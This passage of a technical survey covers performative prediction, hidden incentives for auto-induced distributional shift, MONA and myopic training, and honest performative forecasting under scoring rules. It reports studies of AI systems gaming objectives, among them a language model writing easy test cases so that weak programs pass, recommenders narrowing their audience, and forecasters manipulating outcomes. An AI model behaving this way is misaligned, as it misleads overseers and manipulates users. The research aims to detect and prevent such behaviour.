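| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though it overstates the chance of heads. The expected squared loss is the variance of the coin plus the square of the forecast's error. These are 0.1875 and 0 for the stable model, and 0.1789 and 0.0044 for the optimal model. The optimal model's exaggerated forecast moves the chance of heads further from one half, which makes the coin more predictable, and the variance falls by more than the squared error rises.

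Retraining can't reveal this advantage, because θ = 1/3 has a loss of 0.1944 on the data from the stable model, which is higher than the loss of the model already in use. The benefit appears only after θ = 1/3 is deployed. Even then, retraining would move θ back to 0.267, then 0.253, and eventually 0.25.

The optimal model can also be too cautious. If s = −0.2, so that outcomes move away from the forecast, it forecasts 0.643 when the true chance is 0.671. A slightly higher forecast would be more accurate but would bring the coin closer to an even chance.

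### When retraining converges

The coin example is easy because one can calculate the coin's response. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining also converges for unknown distribution maps if the loss satisfies two conditions on its *gradient*, the slope with respect to the model's parameters. The loss is *β-smooth* if the gradient changes by at most β when a data point or the parameters move by one unit. It is *γ-strongly convex* if, for fixed data, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2.

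Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data induced by θ. Then for any two models,

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (sβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

If sβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. There is then exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

The proof compares the data from the two models. By the definition of sensitivity, the average distance between these datasets is at most s‖θ − φ‖. By smoothness, the average gradients on the two datasets, at any fixed parameters, then differ by at most βs‖θ − φ‖. At G(θ), the gradient on the first dataset is zero (assuming the minimum isn't at the edge of the allowed range), so the gradient on the second is at most βs‖θ − φ‖. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the minimum on the second dataset, G(φ), is at most βs‖θ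 − φ‖/γ from G(θ).

Setting φ to the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by at most sβ/γ. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, as in the sequence above. Reducing the distance a hundredfold then takes three rounds, whereas with a factor of 0.9 it could take 44. The condition resembles the one Cheng and Boots found for imitation learning.

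Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for taking a single gradient step after each deployment instead of fitting the model exactly, though it requires a lower sensitivity. Limited data are a bigger problem. To get within a distance δ of the stable point, their theorem uses a sample of order 1/(sδ)^m in each round, where m is the number of values in a data point. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, that is about 125,000 data points if each has three values and 5 × 10¹⁸ if each has eleven, ignoring constants and a logarithm. This is a worst-case guarantee, and it is of no practical help to a lender with ordinary loan records.

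### Retraining that never settles

Retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition, in which the outcome y is a fixed function of the deployed model.

Without strong convexity, retraining can oscillate forever even when feedback is very weak. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces y = sθ, where β and s are positive. The loss is linear in θ, so its minimum jumps from one end of the range to the other whenever y changes sign. If the deployed θ is positive, y is positive, and retraining gives θ = −1. That model makes y negative, so the next one is θ = 1, and so on. The stable model is θ = 0, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

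Removing smoothness has a similar effect. Suppose the loss is C·max(−1, yθ) + γ(θ − 1)²/2, again with y = sθ. The first term has a sharp corner where yθ = −1, and when C is very large, retraining from θ = 2 moves θ to that corner, at −1/(2s). The next retraining moves it back to 2. With s = 0.1, θ alternates between 2 and −5.

The remaining counterexample has a well-behaved loss, (y − θ)², but the outcome y depends too strongly on the prediction θ. If y = 1 + sθ, retraining replaces θ with 1 + sθ. At s = 1, each retraining adds 1 to θ, so no stable model exists. At s = 2, a stable model exists at θ = −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and so on, moving further from −1 each time.

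The model can diverge in this last case because θ is unbounded. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model always exists if the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, the loss is continuous and convex, and the sensitivity is finite, however large. This result is close to the one from 1954 and, like it, gives no method for finding the stable model.

### The distance from stable to optimal

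Even when retraining converges, it leads to the stable model, which may have a higher loss than the optimum. Let L be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model and every optimal one satisfy

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Ls/γ

If d is this distance, strong convexity makes the loss of θ_O on the stable model's data higher than the loss of θ_S by at least γd²/2. But the loss of θ_O on the data it induces is no higher than the loss of θ_S on the stable model's data. Switching from the stable model's data to the data θ_O induces must therefore lower the loss of θ_O by at least γd²/2. The two distributions are at most sd apart, so the switch can lower the loss by at most Lsd. Hence γd²/2 ≤ Lsd, which rearranges to the bound.

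In the coin example, L = 1 if θ is at most 1/2, which keeps forecasts between 0 and 1. The bound is then 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083.

The bound is reassuring only when feedback is weak. If b = 0.1 and s = 0.6, retraining still converges to θ = 0.25, with a risk of 0.1875. But the performative risk now curves downwards and reaches its minimum at the edge of the range, θ = 1/2. When X = 1, that model forecasts heads with certainty and the true chance is 0.9, so the risk is only 0.1. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that the performative risk can curve downwards even when retraining is guaranteed to converge, which makes the optimum harder to find than the stable point. Later work examined how to look for the optimum and whether a forecaster should.

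### Loan applicants who adjust their records

Perdomo and colleagues applied their theory to *strategic classification*, in which people change their records to get a better score from a classifier. Economists would call this a Stackelberg game, where one side moves first and the other responds. For example, a bank chooses a model, and applicants adapt to it. The performatively optimal model is the bank's best choice given how applicants will respond.

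The simulation uses 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, chosen so that about 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. Each record has ten features, scaled to have the same spread. The bank predicts default using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which makes the loss strongly convex. Applicants can change their use of existing credit, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans, but not the other features, such as age.

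The applicants' reactions come from a formula. Each applicant wants a low predicted risk but pays a cost of (x′ − x)²/(2s) for changing a feature from x to x′. If θ is the feature's weight in the model, the best compromise is

x′ = x − sθ

so a larger s means cheaper changes and stronger reactions. The sensitivity of the distribution map is at most s, because changing the weights by some amount moves every record by at most s times that amount. The changes have no effect on whether the applicant defaults.

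Retraining converged within a few rounds when s was small and diverged when s was large. In a version with only two features, both open to manipulation, retraining reached a stable point close to the optimum for small s and oscillated for large s.

The theorem covers very little of this behaviour. With the penalty in the simulation, γ/β is at most about 0.027, and only the smallest sensitivity mentioned, 0.01, met the condition. At that value, a feature with a weight of 1 moves by a hundredth of its standard deviation, which a bank would hardly notice. None of the tested values met the stricter condition for single gradient steps, but that method also converged when s was small. The theorem's condition is sufficient even in the worst case, so training on a particular problem may converge under much stronger feedback.

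The simulation assumes that all applicants know the model's weights, face the same costs and respond immediately and exactly, so a bank can't use it to estimate how strongly real applicants would react. Perdomo and colleagues call the experiment semi-synthetic because only the initial records are real. They also treat the dataset as the whole population, which avoids the sampling problem.

### Neural networks

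Requiring strong convexity in the parameters rules out most neural networks, whose loss usually has many local minima. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this requirement by treating the induced distribution as a function of the model's predictions. Common losses, such as squared error, are strongly convex in the prediction even when they aren't convex in the weights.

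Their theorem guarantees convergence if √(Cs) M/γ is below 1. γ measures the curvature of the loss in the predictions, and M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction. C can be taken as the largest factor by which deployment makes any kind of case rarer. The sensitivity s is now based on the χ² divergence, a stricter measure of distance that is infinite if one model induces cases that can't occur under another.

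This excludes the credit simulation, because moving a finite set of records by slightly different amounts produces different sets of values. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore model a rejected applicant as drawing new values for the features that are easy to change, much as someone might reword a rejected social-media post and resubmit it. They report that neural networks reached stable classifiers on real data shifted in this way.

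The theorem still assumes that each round of training finds the best network for the current data, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. It also guarantees full convergence only if averaging the predictions of any two models in the class yields another model in the class. Networks of a fixed size generally lack this property, so for them the theorem guarantees only that retraining gets close to a stable classifier.

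### Outside drift

A bank's data also change for reasons unrelated to its model. Lee and Zrnic extend the convergence theorem to their mixture of induced and external data. If a share α of the data is external, one round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most

(1 − α)sβ/γ

Data that do not depend on the model can therefore stabilise retraining. For example, under squared loss, retraining diverges if every outcome is y = 1 + 1.5θ. But if half the data come from people whose outcome is 0 regardless of the model, retraining replaces θ with 0.5 + 0.75θ at each step and converges to 2.

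The external part may itself move, and the stable point moves with it. If the outcome among the people who ignore the model rises by 0.1 per round, the stable point rises by 0.2, and retraining ends up 0.8 behind it. Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess risk, compared with always using the current stable model, by

K/(1 − q) × (initial distance + total movement of the stable point)

where q is the largest value of the contraction factor and K is the most that the performative risk can change per unit of θ. Retraining therefore copes well with slow drift, but the bound gives little assurance if outside conditions change sharply from one round to the next.

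## Hidden incentives to shift the data (2019–2020)

Repeated retraining fits each model to existing data, so it never selects a model based on the data that model will produce. Some other training methods do select models this way, even if nobody intended it. Krueger presented this problem at a workshop in May 2019, in a talk titled *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. The full paper by Krueger and colleagues followed in September 2020.

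Krueger and colleagues define *auto-induced distributional shift* (ADS) as a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. The collision alarm and the news recommender can both cause such a shift, but only the alarm's designers want it. The recommender's accuracy score rises when its predictions improve, but also when its users become easier to predict. They call this a *specification problem*, because the score defines the goal but not which ways of reaching it are acceptable.

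Designers could try to penalise every unacceptable way for a system to raise its score, but Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable to list them all for a real-world system. Using people's ratings as the score doesn't avoid the problem, because a system might raise its ratings by changing what people like. The paper therefore focuses on the choice of learning algorithm, which can prevent training from rewarding whole classes of strategy. Removing a recommender's incentive to change readers' tastes is different from rewarding it for keeping those tastes fixed. That reward would give it an incentive to withhold a good argument that might change a reader's mind.

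### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour at a rate above chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

On the news site, there is an incentive to drive readers away if some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. This incentive can stay hidden if the algorithm adjusts the recommender using only the click that follows each recommendation, because a reader's departure affects only later clicks. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, for instance because predicting which articles will make readers leave is too hard.

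Engineers routinely hide incentives. For example, a model could score perfectly on a test set by memorising the answers, so engineers keep the test set out of training. Hidden incentives are dangerous when engineers don't realise that some feature of the algorithm is hiding them, because a change that seems harmless may then reveal them.

If a recommender behaves well, the incentive may be hidden, or the recommender may have had too little training to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two simple environments, which they call *unit tests*, where any learner should be able to exploit an incentive once it is revealed. In both, the learner can accept a worse score now to get easier data at the next step. A myopic learner, trained only on the immediate loss or reward, should ignore this option because the benefit comes later, and it passes the test if it does.

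### Sacrificing one prediction for another

The supervised test has no inputs. At every step the learner predicts two numbers, and its loss is the squared error. The second target is random, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first target is exactly 0 if the learner's second prediction at the previous step was above 0.5. Otherwise it is random, with mean 0 and variance σ².

For the current step, the best prediction is 0 for both targets. Raising the second prediction to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss at that step but removes σ² from the loss at the next, so it lowers the total loss over time whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both targets has a total squared error of 2 per step on average, compared with about 1.25 for one that always predicts 0 for the first and just over 0.5 for the second.

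Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find the second solution. Each update moves the second prediction towards the latest value of its target, and these values average 0. The update doesn't account for how the prediction affects the next step.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

The reinforcement learning test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here, a single agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe. Its rewards are:

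| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting rather than cooperating raises the current reward by 1/2, whatever the previous move was, but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. If an agent cooperates with probability p at every step, its average reward is (p − 1)/2, which increases with p.

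The agent has one adjustable number, which determines its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely if a high reward follows it. They set the weight on future rewards to zero, so the agent should learn to defect. It did, and the ordinary supervised learner also passed its test.

### Population-based training

The researchers then added a second layer of training, called population based training, without changing the loss or the rewards. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues had introduced this method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that engineers otherwise choose by hand, and had used it for machine translation and image generation. Li, Dalibard and colleagues described a more general version in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based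 Training* (2019) and used it to train a model that synthesises human speech. Engineers might well add such a method to a recommender just to make it more accurate.

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. In the version Krueger and colleagues used, each learner trains by itself for an interval of T steps. The algorithm then ranks the learners by their loss or reward on the last step, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to the hyperparameters before the next interval. Since the copies include the trained parameters, this outer loop can spread a behaviour directly through the population. Most other tuning methods could affect behaviour only through settings such as the learning rate.

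With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed both tests, raising the second prediction in the supervised test and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma. They explain that a larger population is more likely to contain an outlier that does exceptionally well through non-myopic behaviour, which copying then preserves and spreads. Shorter intervals mean more rounds of copying.

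### Why selection favours cooperation

One possible explanation is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period. If an interval has ten steps, cooperating at the ninth raises the reward at the tenth, and that reward determines the ranking. But cooperation also appeared with T = 1, when the algorithm ranked the learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest a second mechanism, the correlation between a learner's present and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, and so receives the higher rewards in the bottom row of the table.

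REINFORCE adjusts the policy according to the reward each action earns after a given previous move, and defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating. The population ranking compares whole learners, and each learner's previous move came from nearly the same policy as its current one. A learner that cooperates with probability p therefore has an expected reward of (p − 1)/2 on any single step. Because this increases with p, ranking by reward favours cooperators on average, although the reward from one step is a very noisy measure.

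The paper illustrates this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. After every step, the algorithm replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best. The table shows each agent's move and reward.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | agent 1 replaces agent 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | agent 2 replaces agent 1 |
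| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces agent 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces agent 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces agent 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces agent 2 |

Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps and say that the cycle then repeats. But under the same rules, both defectors fall behind at step 3 and cooperators replace them, so from step 6 all five agents cooperate again. An agent gains from defecting only while it still benefits from its earlier cooperation.

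The example doesn't explain how cooperation gets started. If one of five steady defectors switched to cooperating, it would earn −1 on its first step, and the algorithm would overwrite it immediately. In the experiments, the learners started with random policies, so some were already inclined to cooperate.

To test the first mechanism separately, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last T steps. Non-myopic behaviour appeared only when T was greater than 1. A longer optimisation period can therefore reveal the incentive without copying between learners.

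### Q-learning with no outer loop

The other control experiment used a single Q-learning agent to test correlation. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action from experience. Krueger and colleagues again gave future rewards zero weight. The agent normally took the action with the higher estimate, but on 10% of steps it chose at random.

If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be either action, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But its previous move is usually the same as its present one, so it mostly experiences cooperating during runs of cooperation, when the reward is 0 per step. When it occasionally defects, it receives 1/2, and its estimate of the reward for defecting rises. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts defecting regularly and receives −1/2 each time, until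 the estimate falls below the one for cooperating again.

In three of the five runs shown in the main paper, the agent kept cooperating on roughly 80–90% of steps, and its estimates for cooperation and defection both stayed near −0.07. These values mean that about 7% of cooperative moves and about 57% of defections followed a defection. Because the agent must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, these figures imply it cooperated about 86% of the time, consistent with the observed range.

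The appendix makes the result look weaker. In a larger set of 30 runs, including the first five, the agent mostly cooperated in only ten. The researchers also gave every run a favourable start by setting the previous move to "cooperate" and giving the agent an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. This matters for a later dispute over how easily non-myopic behaviour arises. The 2023 essay *Non-myopia stories* claimed that nobody had demonstrated it without *meta-learning*, the use of an outer training loop. A reader replied by citing the Q-learning result. It is a valid counterexample, but it depends on how the experimenters set up the first step.

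The cooperation lasted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they had no proof that it would last indefinitely. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that may explain why the agent wavers. Agents that learn the values of actions, as in Q-learning, can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one that takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Steady cooperation isn't ratifiable, because an agent that has been cooperating would earn more right now by defecting. If the theorem applies to the unit test, the agent can't settle on cooperation permanently. It could still switch back and forth forever, since the paper also describes cases in which a learner never converges to any policy.

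### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment. With N learners and N copies, each learner takes one action, receives its reward, and moves to the next copy. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to the same copy before the next ranking.

In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping gives the benefit of a cooperative move to the next learner to arrive, which is a competitor in the ranking. A cooperator earns 1/2 less than a defector that arrives after the same previous move, and its own past cooperation no longer makes up the difference. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and it kept the Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten with T = 1, where agents still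 cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method assumes that the copies don't influence one another and remain similar enough for one policy to suit them all. Both conditions are easy to meet when the environment consists of a single previous move, but much harder to meet when it is an audience.

### A simulated news site

To examine a more realistic case, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, and a small neural network that knows the user's type chooses the article for the top position. The user then clicks on an article. The choice of top article has two effects on later steps:

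- Users of that type become more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the top article interests them. This changes the mix of users and is a form of covariate shift.
- Users of that type become more interested in articles like the top one. This changes what a given user clicks on and is a form of concept shift.

In the simulation, the site's mix of users changed at a rate of 0.03 and their interests at a rate of 0.003. The researchers trained 20 recommenders in each of 20 trials, with and without population-based training, using the same random seeds for both. Each recommender had its own copy of the site. Every ten steps, population-based training replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate, but did not change the hyperparameters.

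With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the audience changed faster, and users' interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

Faster drift doesn't by itself show that training had revealed a new incentive. Every recommendation in the simulation changes the audience, as Krueger and colleagues emphasise, so a recommender that learns quickly could change it quickly as a side effect. They therefore also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less shift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy, and with more shift above it. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive. This comparison helps, but it can't fully separate cause from effect, because a narrower audience is easier to predict and so raises accuracy too.

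The result held as long as the initial audience was roughly evenly mixed and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that if interests change too quickly, the recommender has to keep relearning them and gains less from a narrower audience.

Context swapping did not work here. It mainly slowed learning in recommenders without population-based training, and it had no significant effect on the shift in recommenders with population-based training. The copies of the site develop different audiences, so a recommendation that suits one audience may be wrong for another. Krueger and colleagues thought the method unsuitable for this environment but tested it for completeness.

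The unit tests show that a training method can reveal an incentive even when its inner learner is myopic, but they don't measure how often this happens in products. Krueger and colleagues see the simulated site as evidence that an algorithm that fails the tests will also reveal such incentives elsewhere, but that evidence comes from one algorithm in one environment with simulated readers. Later researchers studied influence on users more directly.

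### Myopia as a safeguard

If myopic training works as intended, it prevents a whole class of strategies without anyone having to list them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses it against *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Training optimises each action only for that action's own reward, but part of the reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be good.

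In one experiment with MONA, a language model writes test cases for a programming task, then a program that has to pass them. The reward for the first step depends on whether the test cases are correct, not on whether they cover the whole task. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the model for the combined result of both steps, and the model learned to write easy test cases that a poor program could pass. With MONA, the programs scored lower on the model's own test cases but higher on separate, high-quality ones.

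MONA's protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In a task about loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of a model finished the job, and the reward hacking came back. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, and it gives up good strategies that no overseer would foresee. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

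The unit tests also suggest caution in choosing among systems trained with MONA. Engineers who train several and keep the one with the best score over whole episodes are running an outer loop, which could favour the long-term strategies that MONA is meant to exclude. Choosing once among a few systems, though, exerts far less pressure than thousands of rounds of copying.

Myopic training may also fail to produce a system that reasons myopically. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. But if the agent believes that its predecessors reasoned the same way, it may treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. It then expects a total of −9 for this episode if it presses and 0 if it refrains, so it refrains even though it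 places no value on the future. This is the same correlation mechanism as before, but here it works through the agent's reasoning, so changes to the training algorithm may not remove it.

Opinions differ on how much protection remains. *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that systems that optimise the return on a single action might be less likely to seize power than those that optimise the return on a whole episode. A month later, Redwood Research argued that systems shaped entirely by local rewards may still respond to distant ones, such as a rival country's promise to reward them later for their help.

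*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes trying the prisoner's dilemma on large language models (HI-ADS means hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift). It reports no results. The main difficulty is that the test was designed for learning algorithms, and nothing in the setup makes the rewards in the table a trained language model's goal. A prompt could explain the goal, but the outcome might depend heavily on the wording. The proposal instead recommends fine-tuning the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning, and says cooperation after that would be fairly strong evidence of danger. Even then, the model might cooperate because it is imitating people in its training data who plan ahead, or defect because its training data included descriptions of the test.

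## Choosing a model for the shift it causes (2021–2026)

Krueger and colleagues looked for ways to stop training from favouring models that make their own data easier to predict. Researchers in performative prediction deliberately sought such models, because repeated retraining can settle on a poor model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, even when retraining reliably converges to it.

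In their example, deploying θ makes every outcome z = sθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. If φ is the deployed model, the best fit to its data is θ = (sβ/γ)φ. For sβ/γ below 1, retraining therefore shrinks θ towards 0, the only stable model. Substituting sθ for z gives the performative risk:

(γ/2 − sβ)θ²

When s is greater than γ/(2β), the bracket is negative, and every other model has a lower risk than the stable one. So for any s between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to the worst model available. The earlier bound on the distance between stable and optimal models still holds, but if θ can range from −1 to 1, it only places the optimum within some distance greater than 1 of the stable model, so it doesn't rule out any model.

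### When the performative risk is convex

A designer who wants the optimum would like the performative risk itself to be convex, so that moving downhill always ends at the lowest point. A convex loss alone doesn't guarantee this, so Miller and colleagues add a condition on the distribution map, which they call *mixture dominance*. Take any two models and the model halfway between them. Any fixed model must have an average loss on the halfway model's data that is no higher than its average loss on an equal mixture of the other two models' data. The same must hold for unequal mixtures. If the loss is also β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, the performative risk curves upwards at a rate of at least

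γ − 2sβ

Here γ is the curvature when the data stay fixed, and the data's response can reduce it by at most 2sβ. The risk is therefore convex if s is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. The example above shows that no higher limit would guarantee convexity.

Mixture dominance holds for a yes-or-no outcome whose probability is linear in θ. It also holds if the loss is convex in the data and deploying θ shifts or stretches the data in proportion to θ. The credit simulation has this kind of shift, since each applicant moves a feature by s times the feature's weight. In some of these cases the performative risk is convex however strong the feedback is. Miller and colleagues give the example of forecasting an election margin, where a forecast of a large margin keeps some voters at home. If the true margin changes linearly with θ, so does the forecasting error, and the squared error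 is therefore convex in θ.

The stable and optimal models can differ even under convexity. Suppose the data have mean m and standard deviation sθ, and the model predicts a single number θ under squared error. Retraining reaches m in one step and stays there, because the spread of the data doesn't affect the best fit to them. The optimum is m/(1 + s²), since a smaller θ makes the data less variable. With m = 10 and s = 1, the stable model predicts 10 and the optimal one predicts 5, with half the loss.

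### Learning the distribution map

Even if the risk is convex, the designer can't calculate its slope from the current data, because the slope depends both on how the loss changes on those data and on how the data would shift with the model. Retraining accounts only for the first. The designer can estimate the whole slope by deploying slightly altered models and comparing their losses, but this takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples for a model with d parameters and a permitted excess risk of Δ. With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

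Miller and colleagues propose to estimate the distribution map first and then optimise on paper. Their algorithm assumes that the data have the form z = z₀ + μθ, where z₀ is a data point without feedback and μ is an unknown matrix:

1. Deploy n randomly drawn models, observe a data point from each, and estimate μ by least squares.
2. Deploy the model θ = 0 another n times to collect examples of z₀.
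3. For each candidate θ, predict its data by adding the estimated μθ to the recorded examples, and choose the θ with the lowest average loss on its own predicted data.

If a data point has about as many values as the model has parameters, the algorithm needs on the order of d/Δ samples, or 1,000 in the same example. In the credit simulation, a few thousand samples were enough for this algorithm, while the method of comparing altered models had not fully converged after a million. The algorithm did almost as well at s = 100 as at s = 0.0001, although s = 100 is far outside the range covered by the convexity theorem.

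At s = 0.0001, the algorithm was also clearly more accurate than two gradient-based forms of retraining, and Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that stable models are much worse than optimal ones even under weak feedback. But at that setting an applicant changes a feature by only a ten-thousandth of the model's weight on it, so the data hardly depend on the model. Slow convergence of the retraining methods seems a likelier explanation. The simulation also favors the algorithm, because its applicants respond exactly as the algorithm assumes. A real bank would have to make loans using randomly drawn models to estimate μ. It also couldn't easily confirm that the resulting model was optimal, because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, that means comparing the model with every other model on the data each would induce.

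### An honest forecast with the highest loss

The choice between stable and optimal models is simple when the model is a single published probability. In a constructed example, a forecaster publishes a probability p for an event, which then happens with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the forecaster always republishes the frequency that followed the previous forecast. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and so on, and they converge to 0.5. This is the only forecast that comes true. The expected loss works out as 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest at exactly that point:

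| Forecast | True chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

As in the coin example, the lower variance outweighs the error. A forecast of 0 or 1 is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the loss, but it lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.16. In the notation above, β = γ = 2 and s = 0.6, so the example lies between the two limits, where retraining converges but the risk curves downwards.

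### Proper scoring rules

Economists and statisticians have long designed payments that reward honest forecasts. A *scoring rule* S(p, i) gives an expert a score for reporting the probabilities p when outcome i occurs. Write S(p, q) for the expected score if the outcomes actually follow q. The rule is *proper* if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q)

for every p and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Squared error with its sign reversed is strictly proper, as is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

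The definition compares different reports under the same q. If the report influences the outcome, then q is a function of the report, f(p), and changing p also changes the q it is scored against. An expert may then gain by making the outcome more certain, because even honest forecasts score higher when the outcome is more certain. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), partly because of proposals to build *oracle AI*, highly capable AI systems that only make predictions. They assume that the expert knows f and maximises the expected score, while whoever sets the scoring rule doesn't know f. A report counts as honest if p = f(p), meaning that it matches what the expert believes will happen once the report is made.

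They prove that every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards a dishonest report, even when feedback is weak enough to leave only one honest report. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best report has zero probability of being honest, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. One exception is an event whose probability is 0.3 + 0.4p when the forecast is p. The honest forecast, 0.5, is also the best under squared error, but only because it equals one-half. If the probability is 0.36 + 0.4p instead, the honest forecast is 0.6 but the best is 0.8, and forecasting 0.8 makes the true probability 0.68.

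For squared error and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between the reported probability p and the true probability is at most L|p − 1/2|, where L is the most the true probability can change per unit of p. In the last example L is 0.4, and the gap of 0.12 equals the bound. They also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best report and the true distribution averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These responses are arbitrary, so the figures don't indicate how far off real forecasts would be.

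If there are only two outcomes and L is limited, a different scoring rule can make the gap as small as desired, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability being predicted. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a human expert whose accuracy changes their pay by millions of dollars near a probability of 2/3 and by a few cents near 1/2. They prove that any rule with a tight guarantee has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable part grows at least in proportion to L when L is small.

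The alternative is to change the training instead of the score. If each update treats the latest outcomes as fixed, as retraining does, the expert gains nothing by influencing them, and under suitable conditions its forecasts become honest. Prediction markets come close to the same result if each trader is small. But there may be several honest forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model of a bank run, a newspaper's forecast matches the resulting probability of a run if it is 10%, 60% or 90%. By the formula in their example, a newspaper that starts at 55% and keeps republishing the resulting probability ends at an honest forecast of 10%, while one that starts at 65% ends at an equally honest 90% and has probably helped to ruin the bank.

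### Competing predictors

Another approach is to predict what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. If the forecast affects the outcome only through people's response, a prediction that assumes a particular response can't affect whether it comes true. However, the predictor can still influence which response people choose. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor prevents this, unless the rule favours some outcomes over others or the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random.

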